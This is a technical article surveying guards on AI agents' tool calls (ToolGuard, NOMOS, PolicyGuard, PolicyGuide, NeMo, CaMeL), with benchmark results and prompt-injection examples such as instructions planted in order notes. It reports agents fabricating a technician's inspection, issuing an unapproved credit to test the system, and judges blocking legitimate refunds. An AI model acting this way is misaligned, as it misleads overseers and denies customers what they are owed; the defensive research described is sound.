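A company with a written policy could use a program such as ToolGuard, by Zwerdling and colleagues, to turn it into rules for each tool. According to Yu and colleagues, ToolGuard has a language model use the policy document to write guard code and examples of calls that comply and calls that don't. It then rewrites the code until it passes tests based on those examples. The tests can reveal code that contradicts the model's interpretation of the policy, but may miss errors in that interpretation.

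Kang and colleagues ran ToolGuard's published airline rules with GPT-5.4 as the agent, four times on each of 50 tasks. Success rose from 86.5% to 96.9% on tasks where the agent should refuse a change, but fell from 43.3% to 21.2% on tasks where it should make a permitted change.

False blocks would produce this pattern, though a failed task can have many causes. The share of permitted changes that the agent got right in all four runs stayed at 19.2%, so the guards seem to have eliminated successes on tasks that the agent had completed only some of the time.

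Yu and colleagues examined how such rules go wrong. In their system, NOMOS, a language model extracts candidate rules from the policy, and ordinary code tests them against the tool descriptions. One candidate came from a clause requiring the agent to identify the user before doing anything. It blocked every tool until the user was identified, including the two that identify users, so no conversation could have started. Another would have required the customer's confirmation before the agent could look up a flight.

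The tests repaired or rejected 37% of the airline candidates and 13% of the retail ones. The tests were still necessary with a stronger model, since six of its 91 candidates referred to an argument that the tool doesn't have.

A rule can pass these tests and still block legitimate work. NOMOS therefore replays the rules over runs recorded without a guard and looks for rules that would have refused calls in successful runs. One rule in the development set would have refused 95.9% of those calls. The method flags a rule for a given tool only when this rate reaches 90%. The highest rate in the final sets was 83.3%, on a tool with just six calls, so the method did not flag it, though a team would want to review that case too.

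With the compiled rules, the share of record-changing calls that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline test and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail test. The airline agent also made fewer record-changing calls, 116 instead of 353. Yu and colleagues counted violations against their own encoded reference rules, so breaking a policy clause missing from those rules would not count as a violation.

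On AgentDojo's banking tasks, NOMOS allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or that appear in past transactions. This rule stopped every payment to the attacker's account, but it also blocked payment of a genuine bill whose account number appeared only in the bill. The share of honest tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, though with 16 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

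The systems differ in who or what checks the rules.

| System | Who writes the rules | Who or what checks them |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | a model, from the user's request, or a person | a solver compares each update with the old policy; a person can review it |
| AgentSpec | a person or a model | the user reviews and approves them |
| LeanGuard | a model drafts, people correct | people review the rules; Lean checks the program that evaluates them |
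| ToolGuard | a model, from the policy text | tests based on a model's examples |
| NOMOS | a model, from the policy text | code compares them with the tools and replays recorded runs |

None of the automatic checks shows that a rule means the same as the sentence it came from. Even LeanGuard, which has the strongest proof, covers only the parts of each written policy that a check on tools can enforce. When a language model reviewed the guarded τ²-bench runs, it flagged 88 of the 1,349 runs with feedback that it could assess. Some involved requirements missing from the Lean policy, such as not handing a customer to a human agent too early, and others were the reviewer's own errors. An employee can check three rules like the shop's by reading the code beside the policy and trying a few calls of each kind, but for a policy of many pages, that review may well take longer than writing the rules.

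### What NeMo Guardrails checks in a tool call

The tool rails in NeMo Guardrails mainly check format. The rail for calls compares each call with the list of tools that the application has declared. This list is a basic form of permission, since a model cannot call a function that isn't on it. But the shop has to declare `issue_refund`, and the rail doesn't check the order or earlier calls, so a refund to card 4417 would pass.

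Every violation in the benchmark in *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a permitted tool, so a list of allowed tools would catch none. The checks have to examine the arguments, the resources and the context.

An application declares its tools with each request, so it can make the format check stricter for that request. If the shop's code has already identified the customer's order, it can list the original card as the only valid destination, and the rail will block any other. The shop's code then determines what is permitted, and NeMo only compares the argument with the list.

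A second rail checks tool results before they return to the model. Each result must belong to an earlier call, name the same tool and have the right structure. NVIDIA states that the rail does not check the content for safety, so an instruction planted in an order's notes would pass. The rail also can't verify that a result is genuine, because it compares the result only with the conversation history that the application sends.

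Both rails run in code without a model, and both block any request they cannot parse. When they block a request, the application gets a fixed refusal that doesn't help the model correct the call. The rails exist only in the IORails engine, which NVIDIA still calls experimental. If an operator mistypes a rail's name, the toolkit can fall back to the standard engine, which doesn't run these rails, and only log a warning. Operators can configure it to raise an error instead.

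NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* describes another way to add NeMo's rails to an agent, through the LangChain framework. These rails run before and after every call to the model, including the steps where it uses tools, but they check only the text of each message, not the arguments of tool calls. A response that contains a tool call often has no text, and some models classify the empty text as a violation. NVIDIA suggests turning off the output rails for agents that use tools, but then no rail checks the model's response before the tools run.

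## Rules that depend on what was said in the conversation

The shop's Rule 3 requires the customer to agree to the refund terms before the shop sends any money. Suppose the assistant has explained the terms for the broken lamp and then proposes the refund.

| | First conversation | Second conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's response to the terms | agrees | asks about a replacement lamp |
| Proposed call | order 5120, $60, card 8032 | order 5120, $60, card 8032 |
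| Rule 1, original card | pass | pass |
| Rule 2, $100 limit | pass | pass |
| Rule 3, agreement | pass | fail |

The two cases differ only in the conversation, so a check that uses just the call and the order records gives both the same verdict and gets one wrong.

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, put a number on this loss. Let *A* be the proposed call, *H* the history of the conversation and earlier tool calls, and *p* the probability, given both, that the call complies with the policy. A check that has only *A* gives the call a score between 0 and 1, and its penalty is the squared distance between that score and the truth (1 if the call complies, 0 if it doesn't). The lowest average penalty such a check can reach is

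E[*p*(1 − *p*)] + E[Var(*p* | *A*)]

The first term is the uncertainty that remains after reading the whole history. The second is the extra error from ignoring the history. If 80% of the shop's refund calls follow an agreement, the calls look the same with or without one, and the history always shows whether there was one, then the first term is 0 and the second is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A more elaborate rule about the call can't reduce the second term, because the call doesn't contain the missing information.

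Rules that depend on the conversation are common. Kang and colleagues classified the 43 requirements in the airline policy of τ²-bench by hand and found that only 14 can be checked from a tool call's arguments. Another 10 require checking a record that the agent should have looked up, for example to confirm that a payment card is in the customer's profile, so code with access to the records can enforce them. The remaining 19 depend on the dialogue, for example on whether the agent offered insurance or why the customer wants to cancel.

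### Who writes down that the customer agreed

A developer might require every refund call to include an argument, `confirmed = true`, to show that the customer agreed. But the model fills in that argument, so if it misreads the customer's question about a replacement as agreement, it will probably write "true" as well. Requiring the field could even make things worse, because the model then has to write "true" to complete the refund.

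Models sometimes fill in arguments with events that never happened. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated shop where a technician must declare damaged furniture a total loss before the shop may replace it without collecting it. In one run, Mistral-Large-3 sent a replacement for a $1,899 sofa and gave a technician's total-loss finding as the reason, although no technician had seen the sofa. A check that required a reason would have passed this call, and an employee who reviewed the order later would have found what looked like a documented inspection.

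A successful call isn't evidence of permission either. In another run, DeepSeek-V3.2 found no approval on a customer's account for a $129.99 store credit and told the customer so. It then issued the credit to see whether the system would reject it. The tool didn't check for approval, so the credit went out, and the model concluded that an approval must have existed.

The harness could require the model to cite the message in which the customer agreed. Code can confirm that the message exists and that the customer wrote it, but not that it expresses agreement.

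A more reliable solution is to record the agreement without the model. The shop's chat window could show the order, the amount, the card and the terms, with a button to accept them. When the customer presses it, the shop's own server writes a record, and the model has no tool that can write one. The check then looks for that record:

```
function check_agreement(call, agreements):
    record = agreements.find(call.order_id)
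    if record is missing or record.used:
        return DENY("show the customer the refund terms")
    if record.amount != call.amount:
        return DENY("amount has changed, show the terms again")
    if record.card != call.destination:
        return DENY("card has changed, show the terms again")
    return ALLOW
```

The comparisons matter because a customer who agreed to a $60 refund on one card has not agreed to a $40 refund on another. The shop should also mark the record as used once the refund goes out, so that one agreement can't support two refunds. With such a record, Rule 3 becomes a rule about state, so rewording no longer affects the verdict.

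A button adds a step for every customer, and someone who contacts the shop by phone or email may not have one to press. Some rules are also hard to turn into a form. An airline could put the insurance offer and the reason for a cancellation on a form. But the same policy tells agents not to offer compensation unless the customer asks for it, and only the conversation shows who raised the subject.

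### PolicyGuard: a second model reads the conversation

When a form isn't practical, an operator can have a model judge read the dialogue and decide whether a tool call may run. PolicyGuard, the system in *POLICYGUARD*, places such a judge between the agent and its tools. Calls that only read data run without review. For each call that would change something, the judge receives the proposed call, the company's written policy, a checklist for that tool and the message history, with very long messages shortened. It marks each checklist item as met or not met, then passes or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it sends the agent one to three sentences about what is missing.

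In the lamp example, the judge would mark the agreement requirement as met in the first conversation. In the second, it would block the refund and might tell the agent to answer the question about a replacement, then ask whether the customer accepts the terms.

A language model writes the checklists from the policy, and a model then reviews them. Kang and colleagues compared the airline checklists with the policy by hand. Of the 43 requirements, the checklists covered 34 exactly, eight partly and one not at all. Five of the 48 checklist items were stricter than the policy in some respect, and one free-baggage allowance was wrong. The judge is therefore also given the full policy and told to treat it as the authority.

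The main test used the same 50 airline tasks as the ToolGuard runs, again with four attempts at each. The agent should refuse a change in 24 of them and make one in the other 26. The judge was always the same model as the agent, so no agent had help from a stronger model. The table gives the share of tasks that the agent got right in all four attempts.

| Agent and judge | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
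|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

Most of the improvement came from refusals. With PolicyGuard, all three agents handled all 24 refusal tasks correctly every time. On tasks that required a change, Sonnet improved from 13 to 15 of 26, while GPT-5.4 stayed at 5 and Gemini at 6. The gains were much smaller outside the airline domain. With GPT-5.4, PolicyGuard added about one task out of 114 in retail and the same in telecom.

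Kang and colleagues tested two variations that show where the benefit comes from. In the first, they removed the customer's and agent's messages from the history of a judge that had the policy but no checklist. The judge still handled refusals well, but the agent completed none of its 104 attempts at a permitted change, compared with 26% when the judge could read the dialogue. Without the dialogue, the judge could not find the customer's agreement, so it blocked everything that needed it. In the second, GPT-5.4 reviewed its own calls with the same policy and checklist, which raised its score from 46% to 50%, compared with 58% with a separate judge.

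Counting individual calls gives a less flattering picture than counting tasks.

| Agent | Guard | Blocked on refusal tasks | Blocked on tasks requiring a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | PolicyGuard | 14 of 14 | 95 of 233 |
| GPT-5.4 | ToolGuard | 12 of 15 | 161 of 219 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | PolicyGuard | 3 of 4 | 93 of 255 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ToolGuard | 2 of 3 | 203 of 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PolicyGuard | 18 of 19 | 164 of 296 |
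| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ToolGuard | 5 of 16 | 150 of 202 |

There are few calls on refusal tasks because the agents usually refused without trying a call. For the 14 out of 14, the true rate could be as low as 79%. Kang and colleagues labelled each call by its task and did not judge most calls individually, so the last column is not a rate of false blocks. PolicyGuard should block a booking that the agent attempts before the customer has confirmed it, even if the airline should eventually make that booking. Still, PolicyGuard stopped more than a third of the calls on tasks that required a change, and the agent had to recover from each block.

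PolicyGuard missed two calls, both because the judge accepted a false statement from the agent. One statement was that a gift card would cover a fare difference, and the other was that a certain flight existed. The airline's system rejected both calls, so no harm followed, but code that compared the card's balance with the price would have caught the first mistake.

The judge added between 0.7 and 1.6 cents to the cost of a task, depending on the model. It also added a more noticeable delay, averaging 13 seconds per task for GPT-5.4 and 45 seconds for Gemini. Using GPT-5.4 mini as the judge for a GPT-5.4 agent nearly eliminated the delay but lowered the score from 58% to 52%.

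### PolicyGuide: keeping the agent's place in a procedure

A judge that runs only when the agent proposes a change can't correct earlier mistakes. A telecom agent, for example, should diagnose a fault before telling the customer which phone setting to change. If it gives the instruction too early, it breaks the procedure without making any call that PolicyGuard would examine.

PolicyGuide, the system Kang and colleagues built next, turns the policy into a graph of steps. For the shop, the steps might be to identify the customer, find the order, state the terms, obtain agreement and issue the refund. Before the agent answers each message, a judge starts from the customer's last recorded step and moves forward as long as the conversation and tool results satisfy the conditions. It stops at the first unmet step, and the agent receives guidance on what to do there. Ordinary code stores the position,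 so the agent doesn't have to work it out from a long conversation. A customer can have several requests open at once, each with its own position.

The benefit depended on how much of the policy concerns order. About 54% of the telecom requirements prescribe a sequence, compared with under 5% in airline and retail. With GPT-5.4 as agent and judge, these were the shares of tasks completed correctly in all four attempts:

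| Domain | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46% | 58% | 62% |
| Retail | 60% | 61% | 61% |
| Telecom | 19% | 20% | 61% |

Giving the same graph to the agent instead of a separate judge had little effect. On a smaller set of telecom tasks, the agent reliably completed 1 of 19 permitted changes with the graph in its own instructions and 13 of 19 with PolicyGuide.

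Checking only the final state of the records also misses many runs in which the agent skipped a required step or did one in the wrong order. Two of the researchers listed the required steps for each telecom task and counted a run as valid only if it had the right result and followed every step. By this measure, 56% of runs were valid with PolicyGuide, 13% with PolicyGuard and 18% without a guard.

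PolicyGuide is better at guiding an agent than at stopping one. If the agent proposes a change too early, the system removes the call and requests new guidance from the judge, but then lets further calls through until the customer's next message. An agent that ignored the guidance and immediately repeated the refund call would succeed. PolicyGuide was also slightly less reliable than PolicyGuard on airline refusals (92% versus 100%). It costs about $0.40 per conversation, far more than PolicyGuard, because the judge runs on every customer message.

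### Google's semantic governance policies

Google's Gemini platform now has a preview feature that can block an AI agent's tool calls based on the conversation. According to Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call*, the feature runs outside the agent, at an enforcement point such as Google's Agent Gateway, and checks each tool call the agent's model proposes. It also takes into account the agent's instructions and the company's policies.

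Each call has to pass two tests. One compares it with rules the company writes in plain language. The other checks whether the call matches the user's request, and it is on by default even if the company has written no rules. If either test fails, Google replaces the model's whole response, including the call, with a denial message. The verdict and the judge's reasons go into a log.

Google's example is a finance team's agent that can read files, send email and delete drafts. A company rule restricts unreleased results to the company's own addresses, so the judge allows an email to the controller and blocks one to an outside investor. The agent then reads a document containing a hidden instruction to delete some drafts. The judge blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it.

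The two tests cover different problems. In the shop, the test of the user's intent should stop a refund prompted by a note planted in an order record. It would not stop a refund to a friend's card that the customer asked for, since the call does what the customer wants. To stop that, the shop would need to write Rule 1 as a policy. Rule 3 would also need its own policy. Rule 2 would be harder to enforce as a policy, because the judge may not have the order's earlier payouts.

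Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google, acknowledges that verdicts "may vary" because they come from a language model. She recommends that companies review the verdicts in a trial mode before enforcing them, and use the policies alongside other controls. If a rule depends on a fact such as the date of an earnings release, the company has to put that fact in the agent's instructions. The judge does not evaluate streamed responses, which the model sends piece by piece as it writes them. Help Net Security's report includes no error rates.

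### Code and a judge against the same customers

TACT-Bench compares the two kinds of check on the same tasks. Its simulated shop has 33 tools and a written policy. A simulated customer who does not know the policy wants something it forbids and keeps adapting to the assistant's replies. If the assistant keeps refusing, the customer eventually asks for a permitted outcome instead. The benchmark has 153 of these tasks, made from 17 scenarios in nine versions each, with different names and records. Another 207 tasks have honest customers.

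One check is code that uses the proposed call, the shop's records and earlier tool results. The other is a model judge that also reads the conversation. It is based on PolicyGuard and again runs on the same kind of model as the assistant. Hashemi Rad and colleagues adapted both checks to the shop and wrote the code's rules and the judge's checklist by hand.

| Assistant | Failures: no check | Failures: code | Failures: judge | Honest tasks: no check | Honest tasks: code | Honest tasks: judge |
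|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.1% | 34.6% | 33.3% | 87.0% | 93.7% | 84.1% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 48.4% | 36.6% | 35.3% | 88.4% | 91.8% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42.5% | 30.7% | 28.1% | 94.2% | 98.6% | 88.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.2% | 26.7% | 25.3% | 94.5% | 93.8% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.0% | 29.4% | 30.7% | 96.6% | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33.6% | 27.4% | 26.4% | 95.5% | 97.5% | 86.5% |
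| Mean | 39.3% | 30.9% | 29.9% | 92.7% | 95.6% | 85.9% |

The code lowered the mean failure rate by 8.35 percentage points and the judge by 9.41. With only 17 distinct scenarios, a difference of about one point is too small to show that the judge works better. About 30% of the runs still failed with either one.

That 30% doesn't reflect forbidden actions alone, because a run also counts as a failure if the assistant refuses everything forbidden but doesn't deliver the permitted outcome. An assistant that became too cautious and refused the customer's final, legitimate request would fail in this way. Of the 358 failures without a check, 147 contained a forbidden call and 11 contained another unauthorised change. In the other 200, the assistant did nothing forbidden.

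| Mean share of runs | No check | Code | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden call | 16.1% | 7.5% | 6.0% |
| Other unauthorised change | 1.2% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Only the permitted outcome missed | 22.0% | 22.5% | 23.3% |
| All failures | 39.3% | 30.9% | 29.9% |

Forbidden calls and unauthorised changes together fell from 17.3% to 8.4% with the code, a drop of roughly half, and to 6.6% with the judge, a drop of roughly three fifths. Hashemi Rad and colleagues conclude that both checks fall well short. That is fair, since wrongly paying out in one of every 15 such conversations is a problem for a shop. But in most of the remaining 30%, customers didn't get something they were entitled to, and blocking more calls won't help them.

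The two checks differed much more in their effect on honest customers. The code blocked a call in 2.6% of honest runs, and each time the assistant had proposed something unauthorised. The mean share of honest tasks completed rose, probably because the assistant corrected itself after a block. The judge blocked a call in 24.7% of honest runs. Some of these blocks were reasonable, such as holding a call until the customer had confirmed it, but in 8.1% of honest runs the judge never approved a call that the policy allowed. All but one of those runs failed.

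In one of them, the back office had already recorded an approved refund on the customer's account. The assistant identified the customer, found the approval, read out the details and got a clear yes. The judge agreed that the approval was on record but blocked the call three times for lack of proof that anyone had completed the review behind it, so the customer never got the refund. Under the shop's policy, the approval itself was that proof.

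Two advantages help explain the code's clean record. Before the experiment, Hashemi Rad and colleagues replayed the correct actions for the benchmark's tasks and confirmed that the code blocked none of them. The shop also stores approvals for exceptions on the customer's account, so the code can check an amount or an email address against a record that the model didn't write. ToolGuard had neither advantage in the airline tests, where it blocked far more calls.

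The code had two known gaps, both involving things customers said. Sending a password-reset link to a verified email address is normally correct, but if the customer has just said she can no longer open that inbox, the policy requires manual recovery. Nothing in the tool call or the records shows that she has lost access. In the other case, a refund matches an existing approval in every field, but the conversation shows that the customer wants it for a reason the policy excludes. This case is more debatable because the shop had approved the payment.

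### Wording can change the verdict again

A judge that reads the conversation decides from one more input than `check_refund` does:

verdict = *g*(*c*, *s*, *d*)

These rules take the dialogue *d* as an input, along with the call *c* and the state *s*. The same call in the same state can now get a different verdict because the customer used different words. *g* is now a language model, with many of the weaknesses of a text classifier.

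Some errors hurt honest customers. In one PolicyGuard run with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a customer explicitly confirmed both the changes and the payment and asked the agent to go ahead, but the judge blocked the call because the reply was not the single word "yes". The agent completed this task in all four attempts without a guard, but in only one with PolicyGuard.

Other errors help people who make false claims. Kang and colleagues repeated the 24 airline refusal tasks with GPT-5.4, adding one of two kinds of false customer statement or a misleading note planted in tool results. PolicyGuard had handled all 24 tasks correctly in every attempt. Its score fell to 21 and 23 with the false statements and to 22 with the planted note. The agent without a guard handled between 16 and 18. The judge still helped considerably, but even these simple, non-adaptive attacks lowered its score.

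PolicyGuard's main defence is an instruction to trust values only if tool results confirm them. This works for claims that a record can settle, such as whether an approval exists, but not for a customer's agreement, which no tool result contains unless the shop has recorded it separately. PolicyGuide's judge therefore requires a tool result for facts and eligibility, but accepts the customer's own statements about her choices and consent.

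That distinction makes Rule 3 fairly safe to leave to a judge. A customer can gain money by falsely claiming that a manager approved a payment, if the judge accepts the claim. But when she says that she accepts the refund terms, she has accepted them, so there is nothing to fake. The judge is more likely to err by treating a vague reply as agreement or by missing an unusual way of saying yes. These errors mostly lead to an extra question or a refund that the customer disputes.

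How a customer phrases and paces a request also affects the assistant itself, though not always in the same direction. TACT-Bench ran its tasks in four styles on two models without a check.

| Customer's style | Failures, Mistral-Large-3 | Failures, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | 48.4% | 36.0% |
| Commanding | 54.9% | 34.6% |
| Polite, split over more messages | 46.4% | 33.3% |
| Commanding and split | 52.9% | 32.9% |

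A commanding tone made Mistral fail more often and GPT-5.6 Sol slightly less often. Splitting the request lowered the failure rate a little in both models. In Li and colleagues' test, splitting helped attackers, probably because it made plainly harmful tasks harder to recognise. Each request in TACT-Bench conflicts with a written rule, which still applies when the details arrive one at a time. The changes in failure rate are small for a test with 17 scenarios, and nobody ran this comparison on the judge. But a judge that runs on the same model as the assistant may well respond to tone in the same way, so an operator should test the judge on several phrasings of each request.

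An operator can limit the damage from the judge's mistakes by giving it less to decide. In the shop, code would check the card and the $100 limit, and the judge would check only whether the customer agreed to this amount on this card. The refund would run only if every check allowed it. A customer who misled the judge still couldn't send money to card 4417, just as the airline's system stopped the two calls that PolicyGuard had wrongly passed. Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested their two checks separately, so it is unknown how much combining them would help. The combination would still block any legitimate call that the judge wrongly blocked.

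The operator also has to decide what happens when the judge returns no usable answer. The judge in TACT-Bench lets the call run in that case, which happened 22 times with GPT-OSS-120B. For a refund, it would be safer to hold the call and pass the conversation to an employee, though this would delay the customer.

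## Reaching a forbidden result through permitted calls

A check can judge each call correctly on its own and still allow a result that the operator forbids. Rule 2 of the shop caps payouts at $100 per order, but each call contains only part of an order's total payout. The assistant is also allowed to look up a customer's address and to send emails, but it can use both to email the address to a stranger. Because individually harmless calls can add up to serious harm, Snowflake, a data-platform company, has begun to review its agents' whole runs.

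### A running total for Rule 2

Suppose the assistant refunds $60 on order 5120 three times, perhaps because the customer complained in three separate chats. A $100 limit per call allows all three refunds, and the shop pays out $180. Applying the limit to the order's running total would block the second refund, because it would bring the total to $120.

| Proposed call | Limit per call | Paid out before | Total if it runs | Limit per order |
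|---|---|---|---|---|
| First refund, $60 | pass | $0 | $60 | pass |
| Second refund, $60 | pass | $60 | $120 | deny |
| Third refund, $60 | pass | $60 | $120 | deny |

A running total of refunds is still not enough, because the assistant could follow the first $60 refund with a $60 gift card on the same order. The refund total would stay at $60 while the shop paid out $120. A separate $100 limit for gift cards would allow up to $200 per order, and each additional payout tool with its own $100 limit would add another $100.

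Since Rule 2 restricts an effect and not a particular tool, the check has to work out how much each call pays out, whichever tool it uses, and add up the amounts:

```
function check_payout(call, payouts):
    value = value_paid_out(call)
    if value is unknown or negative:
        return DENY("payout value not defined")
    total = payouts.sum(call.order_id)
    if total + value > 100:
        return DENY("limit for this order reached")
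    payouts.reserve(call.order_id, value)
    return ALLOW
```

An order lookup pays out nothing, a refund pays out its amount, and a gift card pays out its face value. If the shop adds a tool for store credit without defining its value, the check denies every call to the tool until someone defines it. The written rule doesn't specify whether a free replacement lamp counts as $60, $0 or what the lamp cost the shop, so someone has to decide that too.

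The check reserves the amount before the payment runs because a model can return several calls in one response. If two $60 refunds arrive together and the check reads the total for each before recording either, the total is $0 both times and both refunds pass. Reading the total and reserving the amount must therefore be one step that no other call can interrupt. The shop releases the reservation if the payment fails or another rule denies the call.

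After the first refund, $40 of the limit remains. The assistant could still offer the customer a $40 gift card, and Rule 2 would allow it whether or not the shop owes her anything.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

`check_payout` is one of a class of mechanisms that monitor a program's steps and stop it when the next step would break a rule. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules such a monitor can enforce. The monitor can base its decision on what the program has done and is about to do, but not on what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

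Schneider proves that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it reaches a point after which nothing can put it right. Let Γ be the set of runs the rule permits, σ a run, σ[..*i*] its first *i* steps, and τ any continuation:

σ ∉ Γ ⇒ there is an *i* such that, for every τ, σ[..*i*]τ ∉ Γ

With the three refunds, that point comes at the second one, when the order's payouts pass $100. No later call changes that fact. A looser rule that let the assistant overpay as long as it recovered the money later would not be a safety property. The run might end before the assistant recovered anything, so a monitor would have to block the overpayment anyway.

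Schneider describes these monitors as security automata. An automaton has a set of states and a list of permitted moves between them, and the monitor stops the run if the next step has no permitted move. For an order on which the assistant can issue only $60 refunds and $40 gift cards, the automaton for Rule 2 has five states, one for each total it can reach:

```
start --> [ $0 ] --refund $60-----> [ $60 ] --gift card $40--> [ $100 ]
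            |                                                     ^
            +------gift card $40--> [ $40 ] --refund $60----------+
                                      |
                                      +-------gift card $40--> [ $80 ]
```

A lookup leaves the state unchanged. The $60 state has no outgoing arrow for a refund, so the monitor stops a second refund there. The $80 and $100 states don't allow payouts of any kind.

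Schneider's monitors end the run, whereas the shop's check returns a denial and lets the assistant continue. He shows that allowing this response doesn't change which rules a monitor can enforce. He also shows that several monitors together enforce all of their rules, so the shop can write and test a separate check for each rule.

Rule 1 is also a safety property, and so is Rule 3 if the shop records agreements. Basin et al. (2012) note that access rules that depend on earlier events are safety properties too. These rules include much of what LeanGuard's operators over past events express.

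But an automaton can miss violations if its description of the steps is incomplete. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if the definition of "send" includes every way to send one, even those deep inside the system. In the shop, `value_paid_out` likewise has to include every way of paying out value.

The rule "Every customer who returns a lamp gets a refund" falls outside the class. However long the customer has waited, the refund could still come next, so a run never reaches a point where the rule can no longer be satisfied. Stopping the run would only prevent the refund. In the simulated shop that Hashemi Rad and colleagues built, about 22% of runs failed only because the customer didn't get a permitted outcome, and neither of their checks reduced that share.

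A 14-day deadline makes the refund rule a safety property, because a run that misses the deadline has permanently broken the rule. A monitor still can't enforce it, because stopping the assistant doesn't keep the deadline from passing. The monitor could alert an employee on day 13, which may be enough for the shop.

### Labelling data by its origin

Rules about the flow of information also fall outside the class, for a different reason. An email reveals a customer's address if a different address would have led to a different email, and a single run cannot show that. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule. In one of Schneider's examples, the monitor blocks all messages after the program has read a file. This keeps the file's contents out of the messages, but it also blocks messages that have nothing to do with the file.

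Information-flow tracking is a less drastic way of being too strict. It attaches a label to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it. If a program computes a value *z* from *x* and *y*, then *z* inherits the origins of both, and only people who may read both can read *z*:

sources(*z*) = sources(*x*) ∪ sources(*y*)

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Before each call, a check compares the arguments' labels with the tool's rules. The shop could refuse to email a customer's address to anyone not on that address's list of readers, or to issue a refund whose amount came from a product review. The check doesn't interpret the text, so rewording a planted instruction doesn't affect the result as long as the label stays attached.

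Ordinary agents make labelling difficult. The model reads trusted and untrusted text together, and any of it may influence the next call, so a cautious system would have to label every later call untrusted. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, avoids this with two separate models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python.
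2. An interpreter runs the plan, makes the tool calls and labels the results.
3. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, a second model extracts it. This model has no tools, and its answer goes into a labelled variable that the planning model doesn't read.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, written as a Python function, that allows or denies the call based on the arguments and their labels.

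Suppose an employee asks the assistant to refund whatever the notes on order 5120 show that the shop owes. The plan might be:

```
order  = look_up_order(5120)
amount = extract("amount owed", order.notes)
issue_refund(5120, amount, order.paid_with)
```

Someone has planted a note containing a claim that the shop owes $95 and an instruction to issue a gift card as well. The assistant cannot issue the gift card, because the plan contains no such call and the note cannot add one. The note can still change `amount`, so the policy has to catch that change. It can, because the amount comes from an untrusted source, while the order number comes from the employee and the payment card from the payment record.

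The same policy would deny a refund based on a genuine note, because a true note and a false one have the same label.

Like Progent, CaMeL treats the user as trusted, so the shop would still have to add Rule 1 as its own policy. Rule 2 is harder to enforce because CaMeL's policies check one call at a time. A policy function could enforce the limit only if it could look up earlier payouts.

### CaMeL's results and its cost in completed tasks

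*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while keeping "comparable task performance". Later tests confirm the security but show a much larger drop in task performance.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policy checks off and on. *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a competing system, reports a CaMeL run on all 97 AgentDojo tasks, and Nikolaou and colleagues used the same 97 tasks with a different model. *SPA* (2026) tests another system that plans first and tracks labels. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

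| Test | System | Checks off | Checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | CaMeL | 67% | 38% |
| Garby and colleagues, MiMo-v2.5 | CaMeL | 71% | 38% |
| Nikolaou and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 | CaMeL | – | 51% |
| *SecureClaw* | CaMeL | – | 30% |
| *SPA* | SPA | 53% | 29% |

The banking figures cover only 16 different tasks, so they are uncertain by more than 20 percentage points either way. People with a rival system also ran two of the CaMeL tests. But Nikolaou and colleagues built their system on top of CaMeL and had no obvious reason to make CaMeL look bad, and it still completed only about half the tasks. In 22 of the 97 tasks, the plan passed the checks but didn't do what the user wanted. The checks didn't cause those failures, and a stronger planning model might fix them.

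The checks stop many legitimate plans. In the SPA test, adding label checks cut the share of trials that got as far as running the plan from about 81% to 37%. Most of the rejected plans used untrusted tool output as an argument to a tool that requires trusted input. Many ordinary tasks need to do this, such as paying a bill whose account number appears only on the bill.

No attack succeeded in *SecureClaw*'s 629 attacked runs of CaMeL, or in the 588 that finished in Garby and colleagues' test with the checks on. With the checks off, only 5 of 622 succeeded. Separating the two models stopped nearly all the attacks, while the checks stopped a few more and roughly halved the number of completed tasks.

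This doesn't make the checks optional. Garby and colleagues found that about two thirds of the benchmark's combinations of task and attack need a tool call that the honest plan would never contain, so the separation blocks those attacks automatically. An attacker who knew this would target the values instead. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier evaluations for focusing on attacks that add actions. When a plan contains a choice that depends on untrusted data, the data can determine which branch runs, even though the planning model approved both.

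Garby and colleagues also found cases in which CaMeL's interpreter loses a label, so untrusted or secret data passes as harmless. CaMeL has no proof that its label tracking is complete. They therefore designed a small programming language in which every operation passes labels on, and proved in Lean that secret data can affect public results only by changing whether a program finishes.

The Randori agent lets the planning model mark chosen untrusted values as acceptable while writing the plan, before it has read any outside data. In the bill example, the plan could allow the account number to come from the bill. Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks using GPT-5.2 with its checks on. Using Qwen3.7-plus, it completed 75% with these exceptions and 63% without them. The comparison with CaMeL somewhat favors Randori, because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies.

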